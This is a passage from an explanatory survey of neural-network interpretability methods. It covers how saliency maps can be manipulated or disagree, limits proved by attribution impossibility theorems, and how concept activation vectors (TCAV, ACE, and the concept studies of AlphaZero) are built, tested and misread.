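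A map can also change when the same image is stored as different numbers. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add a constant $m$ to every input and adjust the constants in the first layer to compensate. If a unit originally computes $w \cdot x + b$, the new unit computes

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b.$$

All later layers receive the same numbers as before. The table shows what happens to one pixel with a weight of 3 when black changes from 0 to −1 and white from 1 to 0.

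| | Black is 0, white is 1 | Black is −1, white is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a light grey pixel | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Unit's output | $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$ | $3 \times (-0.2) + 3 = 2.4$ |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient × input | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Kindermans and colleagues did this to a network trained on MNIST digits. Both versions were 98.3% accurate. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps stayed the same, but the maps from gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline changed. In the second coding, pure white has the value 0, so gradient × input gives the brightest parts of the digit a score of zero.

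With a black baseline, the map stays the same when every pixel shifts by the same amount, because the value for black shifts too. The map does change if the shift differs from pixel to pixel. The researchers used a hand-drawn cat to design a shift of at most 0.3 per pixel, and the cat then appeared in the map for a digit with either baseline.

Integrated gradients can avoid this problem. The method depends on the difference between the image and the baseline, so a user who shifts both by the same amount gets the original map back. The practical danger is that software often uses zero as the default baseline, whatever zero means in the data. People would notice a cat in the saliency map for a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that they might not notice an equally misleading pattern in audio or text.

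### Changing the image slightly

Even with the network and the coding fixed, two nearly identical inputs can have the same output and completely different maps. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two numbers. At $(1, 1.01)$ the output is 1 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(1.01, 1)$ the output is also 1 and the gradient is $(0, 1)$.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and measured how the saliency maps changed. They first moved every pixel up or down at random by 8 levels, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the maps came from the gradient, DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. However, this random noise didn't substantially change the overall shape of the maps.

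Deliberate changes of the same size did alter the saliency maps. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the pixels in whichever direction moved the map furthest from the original, and kept only the altered images whose predicted label stayed the same. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, but it was still vulnerable.

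Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. For an image $x$ and a target map $h^t$, they searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma \|f(x') - f(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the saliency method, $f$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets the importance of keeping the output the same. They could give a picture of a dog the map of a cat, or a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The attack worked on all six methods tested, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. In 100 trials per method on VGG-16, the predicted class never changed and the median change in the output was about 0.001. The changes to the images were hardly visible.

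Ghorbani and colleagues add the qualification that a gradient map may correctly measure the network's sensitivity at one exact input both before and after the change. In that case the sensitivity itself has changed, as in the example with the smaller of two inputs. The mistake is to treat the map as an explanation of how the network handles similar pictures. A doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy relies on it as that kind of explanation.

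### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attacks geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient turns as the surface bends. For example, moving 0.1 along the edge of a circle turns the perpendicular by about half a degree if the radius is 10, but by 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1.

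They prove that between two points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface, the direction of the gradient changes by at most

$$|\lambda_{\max}| \, d(p, p_0),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby and $d$ is the distance along the surface. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite. In the example, the inputs with an output of 1 form an L shape, and the two points lie on either side of its corner.

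Small changes to each input can have a larger combined effect when there are many inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a single unit that applies a curved function to a weighted sum. If $n$ weights are equal and their squares add up to 1, changing every input by 0.01 in the right direction moves the sum by $0.01\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.1 for 100 inputs, but about 3.9 for the 150,000 numbers in a typical colour photograph. With a single unit, all the saliency scores grow or shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. Changing the ranking requires several units that respond differently.

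The geometric account suggests a defence. When computing the map, Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a rounded version,

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log(1 + e^{\beta z}),$$

and leave the network that makes the predictions unchanged. A smaller $\beta$ gives a rounder curve and a lower limit on how far the map can move. On manipulated images, lowering $\beta$ brought back the original map. A value of about 1 worked well. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad, which gave similar protection, typically needs 10 to 50. When the researchers attacked the smoothed maps directly, the maps moved less far towards the target, so an attacker who knows about the defence has a harder task but not an impossible one.

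However, the smoothed map describes a slightly different function from the original network. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two inputs as $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. With $\beta = 1$, the smoothed version gives both inputs a score of about 0.5 at $(1, 1.01)$ and at $(1.01, 1)$, so the map no longer flips. But at $(1, 3)$ it gives $x_1$ a score of 0.88 and $x_2$ a score of 0.12, although small changes in $x_2$ there have no effect on the original network's output. Smoothing is therefore better for studying a neighbourhood of inputs than for finding the exact sensitivity at one input.

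### Changing the weights

An attacker who controls the network can alter its maps for every image at once. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) continued training existing ImageNet networks both to classify images correctly and to produce misleading maps. In one version, they rewarded maps that highlighted the border of the picture, wherever the object was. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM.

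| Network | Maps successfully misled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| ResNet50 | 97.3% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.8% | 74.4% | 73.7% |

The researchers counted successes on 10,000 images not used for training, using a threshold they chose. They also tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in composite pictures that contained both. With LRP as the target, the swap worked on about 95% of test pictures for VGG19 and on none for DenseNet121.

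Heo and colleagues used one DenseNet121 to test whether the extra training had changed what the network relied on, which would make the new map accurate. They found that deleting the pixels the original map ranked highest affected the original and altered networks almost equally, while deleting those the new map ranked highest had less effect than deleting pixels at random. Deletion tests have problems, but such a large reversal is good evidence that the altered network still used much the same pixels and that its map was wrong.

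A network that predicts people's income shows why this matters. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave high scores to race and sex. After further training, those scores were no longer high, though the network's accuracy was essentially the same. A regulator who saw only the later map would find no sign of bias. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that the network still used race, so the regulator would have to test that directly.

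Saliency maps leave so much room for manipulation because real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a function's rates of change in directions leading away from the data can be chosen freely. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every real case. The functions $x_1$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ then give the same output for all real data, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(10, -9)$. The data determine only the sum of the gradient's two components, which is 1 for both functions.

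This kind of manipulation lowers a network's accuracy more when the saliency method averages over many inputs. Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy to produce convincingly misleading SmoothGrad maps, but only about 1 point for their manipulations of Grad-CAM and LRP. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

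### What complete and linear scores can't show

A saliency map can mislead people even when no one has manipulated anything. With integrated gradients or SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values, a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that changing it would make no difference, though many people read the scores this way.

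Take three functions of a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of raising $x$ slightly from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $3x$ up to 0.5, then $2 - x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| $2x$ up to 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |

Completeness requires the attribution score to equal the change in output, which is 1 in each case. If $x$ were an applicant's income and the output a loan score, the explanation would be the same whether earning more would raise the applicant's loan score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

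*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general theorem about methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. This extends the one-input example to models with many features.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. Second, the possible models include ones that combine any local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption when the local behaviour is piecewise linear.

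Suppose a user wants to use the feature's score to tell apart two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. For any rule the user adopts, the guaranteed success rates on the two kinds add up to at most 100%, a total that flipping a coin reaches by guaranteeing 50% on each.

That result describes the worst case, and trained networks might behave better than the worst functions they could represent. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope 25% to 50% of the time under certain conditions on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the real effects with the scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient,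 SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

The image result is too harsh on saliency maps because the researchers tested individual pixels, while people usually look at whole regions. The result for tabular data is harder to dismiss because people do use scores for single features, such as income, to decide what to change.

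The theorem does not apply to a narrower question, whether a sufficiently small change in a feature affects the output. The gradient answers this reliably, and it is 1, −1 and 0 for the three functions in the table. For larger changes, the user can query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output never changes faster than its input. About 20,000 random queries would detect such an effect over 90% of the time and never give a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, but for a single feature their formula gives a 92% chance of detection with five queries.

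### When methods disagree

People who use several explanation methods on the same prediction often get conflicting results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

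Almost all of them said that scores were not comparable between methods. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those that both put in the same position. If one explanation ranks income, debt and age highest, in that order, and another ranks debt, income and occupation, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0.

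The researchers applied such measures to six methods, eight models and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed for all types of model and data. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between explanations in that study was below 0.5.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. One interviewee described two explanations of a rejected loan that disagreed about whether bankruptcy counted towards the rejection or against it. The explanation in which it counted towards the rejection is more plausible, but it could still misdescribe the model, because a faulty model might treat bankruptcy as a good sign.

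Two explanations can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose again that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, with an average of 0, and that a model outputs $x_2$. For an input of $(1, 1)$, Shapley values require a rule for what the model would output if it knew only $x_1$. Sarpong and Commey describe two common rules:

- Filling in $x_2$ from the data without regard to $x_1$ gives an expected output of 0, and the scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.
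- Filling in the value of $x_2$ that goes with $x_1 = 1$ gives an output of 1, and each input scores 0.5.

The first result shows which input the model uses, while the second shows which inputs carry information about the output. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to unstated choices of this kind and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They also cite the impossibility theorem as proof that disagreement is unavoidable. This overstates the theorem, which limits what people can infer from certain scores but doesn't establish how often two methods will differ.

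Another response is to train the model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control, during training, how much the methods disagree. This would spare users conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness when the model has been trained to produce it. Experiments by Heo and colleagues show that training can change saliency maps a great deal while the network still uses much the same pixels.

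Faithfulness tests can rule out some maps, but they don't always show which one is best. In the breast-scan study by Poolpol and colleagues, the two methods that scored best on the deletion tests produced noticeably different maps for scans without a lesion.

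## How concept activation vectors are built and tested

A saliency map highlights pixels, but people have to guess what the network detected in them. With a concept activation vector (CAV), the user chooses a concept and then tests whether the network's output responds to it. Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs and the test, which they call TCAV ("testing with CAVs").

### From examples to a vector

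To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the user collects striped pictures and random ones, which together form the probe dataset. The pictures don't have to come from the network's training data. The user then runs each picture $x$ through the network up to a chosen layer $l$ and records the activation $f_l(x)$. For a convolutional layer, the activation is one long list of the values of all channels at all positions.

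Next, a linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. Training adjusts weights $v$ and a constant $b$ to make $v \cdot a + b$ positive when $a$ comes from a striped picture and negative when it comes from a random one. The points where this sum is zero form a flat boundary, and $v$ is perpendicular to it and points towards the striped side. Scaled to length 1, $v$ is the CAV for "striped" in that layer.

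Several types of classifier can produce a concept activation vector. The simplest method subtracts the average activation for random examples from the average activation for concept examples. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that this method gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing in their test on tabular data.

The classifier's accuracy on unseen pictures indicates whether the layer encodes the concept in a form that a linear classifier can find. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) report typical accuracies of 80% to 95% in *Explaining Explainability*. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate in every layer, while accuracy for people and objects rose in the later ones. But a network can encode a concept without using it for a given class. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) make this distinction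 in *α-TCAV*, where accuracy is used to test whether the concept is encoded and a further calculation is needed to test whether the network uses it.

### From a vector to a score

To find out whether class $k$ responds to concept $C$, TCAV measures how fast the class's logit changes as the activation moves along the vector:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v.$$

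This is a directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity. It uses the same kind of gradient as a saliency map, but taken at layer $l$ instead of at the pixels, and it gives one number per concept instead of one per pixel. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which that number is positive. For a class with $N$ images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,S_{C,k,l}(x_i) > 0\,],$$

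where the bracket is 1 if the sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise.

Take a layer with only two units, a vector $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and four zebra photographs.

| Image | Gradient of the logit | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | Yes |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | No |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | Yes |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.14 | Yes |

Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75. The score does not depend on the size of each sensitivity. If the second sensitivity were −20 instead of −0.2, the score would still be 0.75, but the average sensitivity would drop from 0.34 to −4.6. A score near 1 means that the concept raises the logit for nearly every image in the class, though the increases may be small. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could account for size, but they prefer the count because it is easy to interpret.

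The sensitivity also describes only a very small step. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) checked it against real changes to images. The researchers trained a network on tissue slides in which the cancerous samples had extra contrast, then altered each test image's contrast by 3% and measured how far the prediction moved. For pairs of images, TCAV's sensitivities identified the one whose prediction moved more only 45% of the time. The researchers' own method, RCAV, which takes an actual step along the vector and records the change in the class's probability, was right for 92% of pairs. Those figures come from an early layer, where TCAV did worst. In three later layers, TCAV was right for 68% to 70% of pairs and RCAV for 83% to 91%.

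In the last hidden layer of most classifiers, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every image. All the sensitivities are therefore equal, and the score has to be 0 or 1. Pfau and colleagues give this explanation for why scores in their own method became more extreme towards the output. Kim and colleagues interpret scores from layers near the output as showing a more direct influence on the prediction, but a strong score there may partly result from this uniformity in the gradient.

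### Scores that change between runs

A different batch of random pictures produces a slightly different vector. Turning the example vector by about 13 degrees, to (0.41, 0.91), makes all four sensitivities positive and raises the score from 0.75 to 1, although two of the sensitivities are below 0.05.

Using more random pictures makes the vector more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under some technical conditions, its variance is inversely proportional to the number of pictures. In their experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as pictures were added. They attribute this to images whose sensitivity is zero or close to it, where a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign. They recommend dividing the random pictures among many runs and averaging the scores.

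Schnoor and colleagues recommend the opposite, a single vector trained on all the pictures, and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. Each image contributes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{S_{C,k,l}(x)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of that image's sensitivity across possible vectors and $\Phi$ converts the ratio into a probability using the normal curve. If $\tau$ is 0.5 for all four zebras, they contribute 0.88, 0.34, 0.95 and 0.61, and the score is 0.70.

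Under the paper's assumptions, each contribution is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. It therefore reflects how certain the sign is, and with enough pictures a tiny positive sensitivity again counts as almost 1. Some instability also remains, because an image with a true sensitivity of exactly zero has a contribution that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many pictures the user collects. This is still more stable than a contribution that is either 0 or 1 with equal probability.

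### The significance test

Any set of pictures produces a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They then run a two-sided t-test of whether the average score differs from 0.5. To account for testing several hypotheses, they also apply a Bonferroni correction, which here halves the significance threshold, for example from 0.05 to 0.025.

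The comparison with 0.5 makes sense because vectors trained to separate two random sets score 0.5 on average, since swapping the sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3. Some later work measures this baseline instead of assuming it. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), for example, describes a control group of vectors trained on pairs of random sets, whose scores the user compares with those of the concept.

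The test rules out concepts whose scores average close to 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test rejected it. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture.

But the test is fairly easy to pass. With 500 runs, even a very small difference from 0.5 is statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 passes by a wide margin. Every run also uses the same concept pictures, and only the random ones change. Thirty arbitrary pictures could therefore give much the same vector every time, and a consistent score of 0.7, even if they have no meaning in common.

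Pfau and colleagues tried TCAV's t-test on pairs of concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, such as textures and "great white shark", or colours and "apron". The test found a significant effect in every layer they tried. They propose a permutation test instead, which shuffles the labels of the example pictures, trains vectors on the shuffled sets, and counts how many of these vectors score at least as far from neutral as the real one. If 30% do, the p-value is 0.3, however consistent the real score is.

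With this test and a correction for multiple testing, RCAV found no effects for the same pairs. Even with the permutation test, TCAV still found an effect of texture on shark recognition in 60% of cases before correction, compared with 13% for RCAV. Nobody knows for certain that the classifier ignores texture when it recognises sharks, so some of these "false" positives may be true, but a test that accepts every concept cannot be used to tell which ones matter.

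Tests of this kind don't check whether a vector's label is accurate either. Nicolson and colleagues point out that a vector trained on striped pictures may also encode another concept that those pictures share.

### Relative vectors

Vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to overlap. To compare such concepts, Kim and colleagues train the classifier on pictures of one against pictures of the other, instead of against random pictures. For hair color, this gives a relative vector that points from black hair to brown hair. For three textures, they get the vector for stripes by training the classifier to separate striped pictures from a pool of dotted and meshed ones.

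A relative score doesn't measure whether either concept matters on its own. Suppose that, for every zebra photograph, moving towards stripes raises the logit at a rate of 0.1 and moving towards dots raises it at a rate of 0.3. If the two directions are perpendicular, the sensitivity along the relative vector from dots to stripes is $(0.1 - 0.3)/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.14$. Stripes then have a relative score of 0, although moving towards them raises the logit for every photograph. Many of Kim and colleagues' results are relative, so a high score for one texture means that the class is more strongly associated with it than with the other textures in the comparison.

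### What the scores revealed

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to the widely used image classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results were as expected, such as the importance of red for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. With only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, TCAV showed that "arms" mattered more for dumbbells than the other concepts tested. This fits an earlier finding that pictures generated to show what a network had learned about dumbbells included an arm holding the dumbbell.

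Other results pointed to biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to race, which confirmed an earlier observation by other researchers. Neither network had gender or race among its classes. These scores are good reasons to look further, but they don't measure how often a network makes mistakes. Testing a network on pictures of men in aprons would show whether it fails to recognise aprons on men.

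Sorting pictures by how closely their activations align with a concept activation vector is a quick way to see what the vector represents. When Kim and colleagues sorted striped pictures by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits and ties.

The medical example concerned diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause loss of sight. The network graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade them by looking for signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels or scars from laser treatment, so Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts. For level 4, the scores were high for the signs a doctor would use and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, the network also responded to a type of aneurysm more common at level 2. The network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and the doctor who reviewed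 the results said she would like to tell it to give that sign less weight at level 1.

This shows how an expert can use the scores to question a model, but it only weakly connects the scores to the network's mistakes. A high score means that the sign raises the logit for level 1, which by itself would make the network choose level 1 more often, not level 2. The sign may raise the logit for level 2 even more, so it would be better to test the difference between the two logits. Kim and colleagues also didn't test whether reducing the sign's influence improved the grades.

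### Finding concepts automatically

TCAV can only test concepts that someone thinks of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, address this with ACE, which extracts candidate concepts from the images of a class:

1. ACE cuts each of 50 images into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, their parts and their textures.
2. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full image, runs it through the network and groups segments with similar activations into 25 clusters.
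3. It keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster and drops clusters that are too small or come from only a few images.
4. It treats each remaining cluster as a concept and computes its TCAV score.

People found the clusters coherent. When shown six segments, one of which did not belong, about 30 participants identified the odd one out 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts labelled by hand. They had more trouble naming the concepts, and on average 56% of them chose the most common word or a synonym for it. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Someone following up the result would run rather different tests depending on which label they used.

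In Inception V3, the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of 50 training images from the class. For police vans, the word "Police" mattered but the asphalt did not, although asphalt appeared in nearly every picture.

ACE ranks concepts by TCAV score, which ignores the size of a concept's effect, so the ranking needs a separate check. Removing the five top concepts from each image made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues also pasted segments of a class's four top concepts at random positions on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network recognised more than 80% of these jumbled pictures. For those classes at least, the segments were evidently enough without the shape of the whole object. Removing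 segments produces unfamiliar images, as in the deletion tests for saliency maps, and the unfamiliarity may itself cause errors. The jumbled pictures are stronger evidence because unfamiliarity would normally make the right answer less likely.

ACE sometimes returns duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea, and some clusters make little sense to people, though none of these reached the top five. It also finds only concepts that correspond to a patch of an image, so it would miss a concept like symmetry.

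### Concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so any human concepts in its network developed independently. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for these concepts with linear models similar to the classifiers behind CAVs. They took about 100,000 positions from human games and used formulas to compute the values of concepts such as whether a player has both bishops or how safe the king is. For each concept, they then trained models to predict its value from the activations of each layer at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

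For many concepts, the predictions were poor for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, accuracy rose over roughly the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off. To see which concepts mattered to the network's evaluation of a position, the researchers fitted a simple formula that predicted the evaluation from the concepts. The value of the pieces was important early in training, while king safety and mobility gained weight later.

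Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw these results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps valued pieces crudely, the one at 32,000 valued them soundly, and later versions improved mainly in king safety. He judged from the moves, not the activations, so his agreement with the results is good evidence for the order in which AlphaZero learned these things, but weaker evidence that the network calculates with the human concepts themselves. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations, and the formula for the evaluation is a surrogate, which could rely on a substitute for whatever the network uses.

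Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people don't already have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. Without using human labels, the researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones, and looked for a vector with few nonzero entries that pointed more towards the preferred continuation at every step.

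Most of the vectors failed the next test, which was whether another player could learn from them. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. The student then trained on some of the positions and tried to solve others. A second filter kept only vectors that were easier to reconstruct from activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

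Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more on random test positions, so part of their advantage may have come from the selected positions being better teaching material in general.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

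| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated to the same square. The weakness later justified sacrificing the queen. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for that concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

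The four players' combined score rose from 25% to 47% correct. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small if it was calculated across the 13 concepts, because an average of 0.85 from eight gains, three ties and two losses would have a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still more than chance, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers say that studying the solutions may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. A second group of players who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the comparison students did, would have helped to separate this effect from that of learning the concepts.

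## What a concept vector encodes besides its label

Anything that helps separate the concept pictures from the others can affect a concept activation vector, whatever label the user gives it. Nicolson and colleagues studied three ways this can make TCAV scores misleading.

For most real networks, nobody knows for certain which concepts matter, so a misleading score is hard to recognise. Nicolson and colleagues therefore generated Elements, a dataset of simple images with four shapes each. Every shape has a colour and a texture, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". An image belongs to that class if it contains at least one striped triangle. Small convolutional networks learned the classes almost perfectly, so the researchers could compare TCAV scores with the class definitions.

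### Entangled concepts

A vector for one concept is entangled with a second concept if pictures of the second concept also lie further along the vector than other pictures do. For example, pictures of triangles might lie further along a vector labelled "red" than pictures without triangles.

Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and all red shapes were triangles. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more similar with each version, and in the third they were nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept. Vectors for different colours pointed in partly opposite directions, so the vector for "red" also encoded "not blue" and "not green".

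For the class "striped triangles", the network trained on the first version had high TCAV scores only for stripes and triangles. The network trained on the second version also had a high score for red, although colour is not part of the class's definition. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading. They think the network is unlikely to have used red, because it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles.

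That argument has a gap because every red shape in the second version is a triangle. A network could therefore treat a red striped shape as evidence of a striped triangle and never make a mistake. Testing it on red striped squares would show whether it does. The TCAV score can't distinguish the two cases, because it would be high in both.

### Different layers, different scores

Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activation $a_1$ of one layer into the activation $a_2$ of a later layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the same concept consistent if, for every input,

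$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2.$$

Two concept vectors are consistent if adding the first, $v_1$, in the earlier layer has the same effect as adding the second, $v_2$, in the later one. A single ReLU unit shows why this is hard to achieve. Suppose $v_1$ raises the unit's input by 1. If the input was 2, the output rises by 1. If it was −0.5, the output rises by 0.5, and if it was −3, the output doesn't change. No single $v_2$ matches all three. Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact consistency requires $f$, the function from the earlier layer to the later one, to be linear except for a component that repeats each time the activation moves by $v_1$. They think a trained network is unlikely to meet this condition.

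Two vectors can have different effects and still give similar TCAV scores, so most users don't need exact consistency. To measure how much inconsistency matters in practice, the researchers checked whether the scores from different layers fell on the same side of the average for random vectors. Their measure is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly divided. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a selection of concepts and classes in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. But 23% of the results on Elements and 14% of those on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

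In one network trained on Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in both. In the ResNet-50, stripes had a positive influence on the classes "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but seemed to have no influence in earlier ones. The researchers suspect that the vectors capture different aspects of a concept in different layers. *GCAV* (2025) merges the vectors from several layers into one, which removes the contradictions but also hides any differences in what the layers encode.

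### Where the concept appears

In a convolutional layer, each entry of a concept vector belongs to one channel at one position in the image. If all the concept images have stripes on the left, the vector may encode "stripes on the left". To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues compute a spatial norm for each position, which is the length of the part of the vector that belongs to that position. If the layer has two channels and the entries at a position are 0.3 and 0.4, the spatial norm there is 0.5. Positions with a norm near zero contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score.

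A network was trained on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, vectors from pictures with stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while vectors from pictures with stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors. Someone whose example pictures all had stripes on the right could have concluded that stripes didn't matter to the class.

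Researchers can deliberately use such vectors to test whether a network treats a concept the same wherever it appears in an image. Spatial norms are not available for transformers, but in a preliminary test on one transformer, scores still varied with location, though much less than in a ResNet-50.

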